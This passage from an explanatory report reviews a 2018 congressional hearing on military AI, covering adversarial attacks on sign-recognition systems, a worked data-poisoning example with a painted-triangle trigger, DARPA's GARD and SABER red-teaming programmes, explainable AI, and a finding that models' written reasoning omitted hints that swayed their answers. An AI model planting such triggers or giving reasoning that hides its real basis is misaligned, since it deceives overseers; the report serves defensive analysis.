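Successive video frames resemble each other, so looks at a sign are not independent in practice, but the false sign still has an advantage. Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed, because the one model that did not store signs resisted all six attacks on it, while the model that was fooled did store them.

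A later test of false signs was much more successful. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes driving vehicles from leading brands past fake signs, ten times per scenario. In 97 per cent of runs, the car falsely displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning. The researchers counted a false display as a success, though this is less serious than making the car brake.

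Porter told Veasey that people could spoof AI systems "pretty easily". This now looks fair for false signs, at least on the commercial systems in the 2025 test, but it was too strong for hidden signs. When Wang and colleagues allowed for the cars' memory, the success rates of some published attacks fell to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker knew the recognition model's inner workings. The military equivalent of a hidden sign is a camouflaged missile launcher, which lowers recall, and the equivalent of a false sign is a decoy, which lowers precision. A drone that circles for an hour has many chances to detect a camouflaged launcher, but also many chances to mistake a decoy for a real one.

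### Tampering with the training data

An enemy can also tamper with a system's data before anyone uses the system. When Langevin asked about data integrity, Porter said people would "try to mess with your data" once they understood how much the algorithms depended on it.

Suppose an enemy slips a few hundred pictures into a training collection, each showing a launcher with a white triangle on its roof and labeled "no launcher". A model trained on the collection may treat the triangle as evidence that no launcher is present. It will still find unmarked launchers, so it will pass a test with ordinary pictures, but it will start to miss launchers when the enemy paints triangles on them.

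The best protection against this is largely outside the model. The Pentagon has to control who can add data, record where each picture came from and check the labels. Porter made the same point more broadly when she told Langevin that AI meant little until one considered the larger system around it. The tests on cars support her point, because the effect of a misread sign depended on how the rest of the car's software used it. Highnam gave senators a similar list of dangers in March 2019 and added that the software itself was vulnerable to cyber attack.

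### What DARPA's robustness research achieved

The intelligence agencies were worried too. On the day of the hearing, a two-day workshop on adversarial attacks opened in Berkeley with money from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation* (Casola and Ali, 2019). DARPA announced its main programme on the subject, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), in February 2019.

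DARPA's *GARD* explains that existing defences usually worked only against particular attacks. If engineers train a model to ignore one kind of sticker, an attacker can calculate another kind to defeat that defence. GARD's researchers were to work out why models are vulnerable, build defences against broad classes of attack and test them in realistic scenarios.

GARD's most tangible products were testing tools. A platform called Armory lets researchers run the same attacks against different defences and compare the results. It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that DARPA acknowledged in 2021 had begun outside the programme. GARD also produced a public set of images for studying stickers that mislead detectors.

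Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said in 2024 that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had passed some of its tools to JAIC's successor. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported his remarks but gave no figures for how well the defences worked. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the work was ending.

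DARPA now funds a programme that attacks complete military systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced the two-year programme, called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). Its "red team", which plays the enemy, is to test attacks on self-driving ground vehicles and then on drones. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop methods and tools.

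Like Porter, SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, is concerned with the larger system. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he complained that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and listed sensors, data links and the physical surroundings as other points of attack. He also thought companies were concentrating on testing language models and neglecting the older kinds of machine learning built into battlefield equipment.

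DARPA's *SABER* acknowledges that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown" because nobody has demonstrated the known attacks in operational conditions. Porter promised research on the problem and DARPA delivered it through GARD, but the Pentagon still cannot say how likely an enemy is to fool the systems it fields.

### Explanations and trust

Porter also said that machine-learning systems were hard to trust because they "cannot explain what they do". Older expert systems, such as tax software, can list the rules behind an answer. A neural network reaches its answer through a very large number of multiplications. Engineers can print every one of them, but the printout will not include a reason such as "the sign is red and has eight sides".

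DARPA's Explainable AI programme was already under way when Porter cited it. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe its goal as systems that users can understand and "appropriately" trust. The word "appropriately" matters because more trust does not by itself make users more accurate. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. A user who accepts every answer also gets 90 right. If explanations lead the user to reject six of the ten wrong answers and four of the correct ones, the user gets 92 right. If the explanations only make the user more confident in every answer, the score stays at 90.

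The programme ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams developed explainable systems and another studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams built models with a structure that people could follow. Others kept the existing model and either fitted a simpler one to its behaviour or produced heat maps showing which parts of an image had most influenced the answer. A good heat map of the altered stop sign might highlight the stickers, so that the user could see something was wrong.

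About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, most of them online and without supervision. In one experiment, people watched an AI agent play a game and then tried to describe how the agent worked. Only those who saw both a heat map and a chart of the rewards the agent expected gave clearly better descriptions than people who received no explanation. People's predictions of the agent's next decision were very inconsistent, whatever explanation they received.

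The programme's managers and evaluator reviewed it in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021), by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues. They had assumed that a more explainable model would be less accurate, but they found cases in which training a system to explain itself also improved its performance. They thought the explanations gave the system extra information to learn from. A computational model of how people understand explanations proved "a bridge too far", and the managers found no method that suited every user. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to a review board, and no system could yet make that adjustment by itself. The managers also dropped a plan to test all the teams on common problems, which let them cover more uses but made the methods harder to compare.

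Explanations can even do harm. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes an experiment outside the programme in which people matched conference papers with suitable reviewers. Most of those who saw passages highlighted by explanation software thought this was useful, but their decisions got worse. In another experiment, an AI's prediction tended to improve people's decisions, but adding an explanation made no clear difference. The AI's accuracy mattered most.

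Porter was right that the systems of 2018 could not explain themselves, but she tied trust too closely to explanation. Her written statement, though not her spoken testimony, also mentioned research on faster ways to verify and certify AI systems. Verification now looks like the more promising basis for trust, because testing shows how often a system is wrong, including errors that a convincing explanation may hide.

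### Reasoning as humans do

Porter's long-term aim was AI that could reason as humans do, "at least to some extent", and so become a partner in solving problems. In her written statement, she imagined a system that would advise a soldier with little time to decide, while discounting the soldier's biases. She called the aim "the quintessential 'DARPA-hard' problem" in the same statement and expected "many false starts".

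DARPA thought these systems lacked common sense. Gunning (2018), in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, gave the example of asking whether an elephant can fit through a doorway. People answer at once, from knowledge that nobody bothers to write down. Programmers had spent 35 years entering such knowledge by hand into a system called Cyc, without producing a generally useful service. Gunning proposed two other systems. One would learn about objects, places and other beings from experience, and researchers would compare it with children up to 18 months old. The other would read the web and build a store of knowledge for answering questions.

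The eventual solution was closer to reading the web. Developers trained very large neural networks to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, then trained them further on problems with checkable answers, rewarding them when the steps they wrote out led to the right result. Gunning had foreseen part of this when he drew attention to networks that learned by predicting what would happen next in unlabelled video. But the new models have no separate store of facts that a person could inspect. Their knowledge is spread through the network's numbers, so it is hard to explain, which is the problem Porter complained of.

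By December 2026 the leading general-purpose models, built by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had met Porter's aim. They can answer everyday questions like the one about the elephant, and they can solve mathematics and programming problems that most people cannot. It is less certain that they would give a soldier good advice in an emergency, when information is missing and nobody can check the answer in time. Because they learn from human writing, they can also pick up the biases that Porter wanted them to discount.

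Porter was wrong about who would build a machine that can reason. She had left such problems to DARPA, but companies solved this one because the market for it turned out to be enormous. They did build on academic research that, as she told Stefanik, DARPA and the National Science Foundation had funded for decades.

The written steps of these models look like the explanations DARPA had wanted, but they don't always show how a model reached its answer. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tested this by slipping a hint into a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. Models often switched to the suggested answer, but their written reasoning gave other reasons and didn't mention the hint. The steps are probably a better guide when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing them down, because it then has to use them.

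## How members of Congress and the press received the testimony

The hearing ran from 3:30 to 4:30 p.m. and ended when the House called votes. The House Armed Services Committee's transcript lists 17 subcommittee members, six of whom asked questions. Don Bacon of Nebraska, who is not on the list, also asked questions. C4ISRNET remarked that few representatives had chosen to "inconvenience themselves" with AI that day, despite its importance.

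None of the seven disputed any limit Porter had named. They were more worried about China, and about whether the Pentagon could hire, buy and protect what it needed.

### Whether the United States was ahead

Stefanik asked whether the United States was already behind in AI. She said she kept reading headlines about America's "looming defeat" in the field. She quoted a Foreign Policy article that put North American private investment in AI at $15 billion to $23 billion in 2016, more than ten times the US government's unclassified spending. The article also reported that China said it held over 20 per cent of patents in the field and planned an AI industry worth $150 billion by 2030.

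"Right now we are actually ahead," Porter replied, but "in danger of losing that leadership position". Stefanik cut in to ask how anyone could measure that. Porter pointed first to academic talent, where she said even the Chinese thought the United States, Britain and Canada had a large lead. She credited that lead to DARPA and the National Science Foundation, which had funded AI research for decades, including during the "AI winters" when interest in the field collapsed. Private firms then quickly turned the research into products. She said China had understood this and was investing heavily in its own universities and start-ups.

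Porter gave no number for the American lead, though she had just told the subcommittee that the Pentagon should judge AI systems by numbers suited to the task. Her reasons for believing in the lead concern what goes into AI research, and a country with the best professors can still have worse drone software. Those reasons do support her warning, because China could build the same strengths with enough money and time.

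On the "race for data", Porter mentioned a New York Times report on Chinese workplaces where people label data. Breaking Defense's *Show Me The Data* quoted the report's description of young workers marking cars, traffic lights, bread and milk in photos and videos. Porter preferred algorithms that need less data, which would have made China's supply of cheap labour less of an advantage. She did not propose to match the Chinese labelling effort.

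Other officials sounded more pessimistic. Defense Daily wrote that Porter's view contradicted the view of senior leaders across the services, but named none of them. The Sociable's *DoD needs ‘more of a startup mentality’* (2018) presented her answer alongside remarks that General Joe Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had made a week earlier. It reported that Dunford thought the military's advantage in AI had shrunk, but in the passage it quoted, he was talking about the country's "overall competitive advantage" and its ability to project power. Porter could have agreed with him, since a country can be ahead while its lead is shrinking.

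### The gap in 2026

Better measures now exist, at least for general-purpose AI models. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. It gave several models the same tasks in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering, and fitted a formula to the results:

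chance of solving a task = σ(ability of the model − difficulty of the task)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and gives 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points of ability triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than 12 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

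Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* seems to contradict this, since it concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". It relied on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, a lead of 2.7 per cent. That percentage means little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the lead to 1.6 per cent without changing any of the models. By the usual formula for chess ratings, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time.

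The two results are compatible. Many questions people ask on Arena are probably easy enough for both models to answer well, so the votes are close. Hard tasks with checkable answers are a better guide to which country is ahead.

Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of model ability, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap might reach nine months. Porter's answer to Stefanik therefore still describes the position fairly well, although none of these tests covers military systems.

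Some of the American strengths Porter cited have held up better than others. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. It also reports that migration of AI talent to the United States has dropped by 89 per cent. Private industry is now a much greater American strength than when Porter testified, while the academic talent she put first looks less secure. The researchers already in the country have not left, but her "deep bench" depended partly on new arrivals.

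A lead in models may also matter less than how widely each country uses them. Kyle Chan, who testified before a House committee in April 2026, agreed that China's best models were several months or more behind. He thought Chinese policymakers cared less about building human-level general intelligence than about using AI across manufacturing, health care, government and other sectors.

### Data, espionage, money and slow purchasing

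After asking Porter about learning from less data, Langevin pressed Deasy on how the Pentagon would make sure that it owned the data collected under its authority. Deasy talked about formats and cloud storage, and Langevin told him that this did not answer the question. Deasy then said that JAIC was too new to have met the problem much and would work out ownership case by case.

Ralph Abraham, a Louisiana Republican, asked who owned the algorithms. Deasy confirmed that companies would own some of the ones the Pentagon used. Neither man connected this with the problems Porter had listed, but it makes one of them, failure on unfamiliar images, harder to fix. The Pentagon may be unable to retrain a failing system without the company's permission and help.

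When Larsen asked about China's top-down model, Porter explained her division of near-, middle- and long-term work. Larsen also recommended a new report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, on what AI needs to support it, including trustworthy systems and skilled people. He was waiting for a second turn when the votes came, and later sent a written question about recruits' ability to work with AI. Deasy replied that the military's workforce and recruitment had a "critical shortfall" and that the department should build up to several thousand people with AI skills. JAIC had about 30 staff in total.

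Jody Hice, a Georgia Republican, asked how the Pentagon would keep China from stealing its AI work. Deasy proposed using AI to spot unusual activity on military networks. Porter thought the problem was wider than hacking. She cited the Thousand Talents Program, through which China recruits scientists from abroad, and said China wanted to obtain American technology and know-how by legal and illicit means. Hice asked to continue the discussion in another setting.

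Porter was right to look beyond hacking. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities "extracted from American models". One way to do this is distillation, in which developers train their own model on a stronger model's answers. They can get those answers by putting questions to a commercial product, without breaking into a network or recruiting a scientist. The committee was arguing for penalties against the practice, so it had reason to stress the practice's importance. If the finding is correct, Chinese developers may find it easier to follow American models closely than to overtake them.

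Veasey asked whether $400 million a year for AI Next was enough to keep the United States ahead. Porter thought it reasonable and said that how DARPA spent the money mattered as much as the amount. DARPA could try risky ideas and drop those that failed. This did not quite answer Veasey's question about what sum was needed. The $400 million was only about 2 or 3 per cent of what private investors in North America had put into AI in 2016, by the figures Stefanik had quoted. Spending at that level could make a difference mainly on problems that companies were neglecting, as Porter had told Larsen.

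Bacon had heard from companies that new technology was already two or three years out of date by the time the Pentagon fielded it. Porter admitted the problem was "not solved". She wanted the department to take in new technology, learn from it and try again in much shorter cycles. Deasy blamed purchasing rules that required him to define a finished product years ahead, when he was trying to plan the next 90 or 120 days. Bacon also asked whether the department's formal requirements kept up with what AI could do, but his time ran out before anyone answered.

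No member asked about autonomous weapons. Langevin had mentioned "ethical and safety considerations" in his opening remarks, but only as part of the new national commission's work. The omission is surprising because the weaknesses Porter listed, including that people can fool AI systems and that the systems cannot explain their results, are most dangerous when a system chooses targets. Members also did not ask about the lack of benchmarks, which she had complained about in writing.

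### What reporters made of it

Much of the trade press treated the hearing as news about JAIC, which made sense for readers who hoped to sell to the Pentagon. Doubleday (2018) published *Pentagon's artificial intelligence center to coordinate military AI projects above $15 million* within an hour of the adjournment. Edwards (2018) reported on a consulting firm's summary of Deasy's testimony, with its details of JAIC's first projects.

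Air & Space Forces Magazine, then called Air Force Magazine, gave more prominence to the contest with China. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, paired AI with cloud computing. The Pentagon's own account, *Artificial intelligence experts address getting capabilities to warfighters* (Cronk, 2018), used only the witnesses' prepared remarks.

| Account | Opened with | Reported "ahead"? | Limits of AI it reported |
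|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking Defense | The Pentagon's trouble with data | Yes | Need for labelled data, lack of explanations, deception |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | The danger of losing the lead | No | Deception |
| Defense Daily | JAIC | Yes | Demands of training, lack of trust, deception |
| C4ISRNET | Thin attendance | No | Lack of explanations, deception |
| MeriTalk | AI and cloud computing | No | Unsuitable commercial systems, need for data, unfamiliar data |
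| The Sociable | Deasy's wish for a "startup mentality" | Yes | None |
| Cronk | Bringing AI to the troops | No | Unsuitable commercial systems, need for data, unfamiliar data, processing power, deception |

The three outlets that reported Porter's "ahead" remark also reported her warning. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported only the warning, so its readers could easily have concluded that she shared the gloomier view.

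The most widely reported limit of AI was that it can be deceived, but only C4ISRNET quoted Porter on the taped stop sign. Breaking Defense described the experiment without mentioning her and said that the tape had fooled the AI of a self-driving car, although the researchers had not tested such a system. Only MeriTalk quoted her complaint about "hype and confusion". Cronk left out her statement that AI systems cannot explain what they do, which was awkward for a department that wanted troops to trust them. None of the seven accounts used the comparison between cats and missile launchers, perhaps because Porter had not made it aloud.

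Several accounts contain mistakes. The Sociable called Porter the founding director of DARPA, when she had been the first director of IARPA, and gave Deasy's Pentagon title as "Chief Intelligence Officer". It also dropped a word from one of his answers, which made him seem to be looking for talent outside universities instead of in them. Air & Space Forces Magazine got the names of both JAIC and the Defense Innovation Unit wrong. MeriTalk wrote that JAIC had brought some 600 projects "under one roof", though Deasy had claimed only a coordinating role for it.

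Defense Daily mistakenly printed Porter's answer about the American lead and a passage from her opening remarks about human-like reasoning as one continuous quotation. Readers could conclude that she was relying on such reasoning to keep the country ahead, but she had described it as a long-term research aim.

### The warning repeated in June 2019

On 4 June 2019 Porter gave a similar warning at the GEOINT Symposium, a conference on intelligence from maps and satellite images. Trajectory Magazine's *Activating AI* (2019) quotes her as calling AI "a bit of a shiny object" and saying that "not every problem is well suited to AI". She advised developers to start by spending time with the people who already do the work, then ask whether they could get suitable data, and choose a measure of success before building anything. This time she gave the example of cats and missiles aloud. She added that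 users would have to show a measured benefit greater than the cost.

According to MeriTalk, Porter also cited the difficulty of reproducing AI results and the lack of built-in security, along with brittleness and spoofing, and called the combination a "very big problem" for critical military uses. Reproducibility matters because a supplier's test is of little use if a second test of the same system gives a different result.

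Porter told the audience that "a pilot is not adoption". Companies that could not explain their data and show repeatable results might win a trial contract, she said, but would then get stuck in "pilot purgatory". Bacon had blamed the Pentagon's procedures for the slow arrival of new technology, but Porter put part of the blame on developers who were so keen to demonstrate an algorithm that they neglected the engineering needed to fit it into a working system.

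Porter was more confident about foreign competition than she had been before Congress. "We will always be ahead if we play to our strengths," she said, and she counted respect for the rule of law among those strengths. Her December warning to Congress that the country could lose its lead was more careful.
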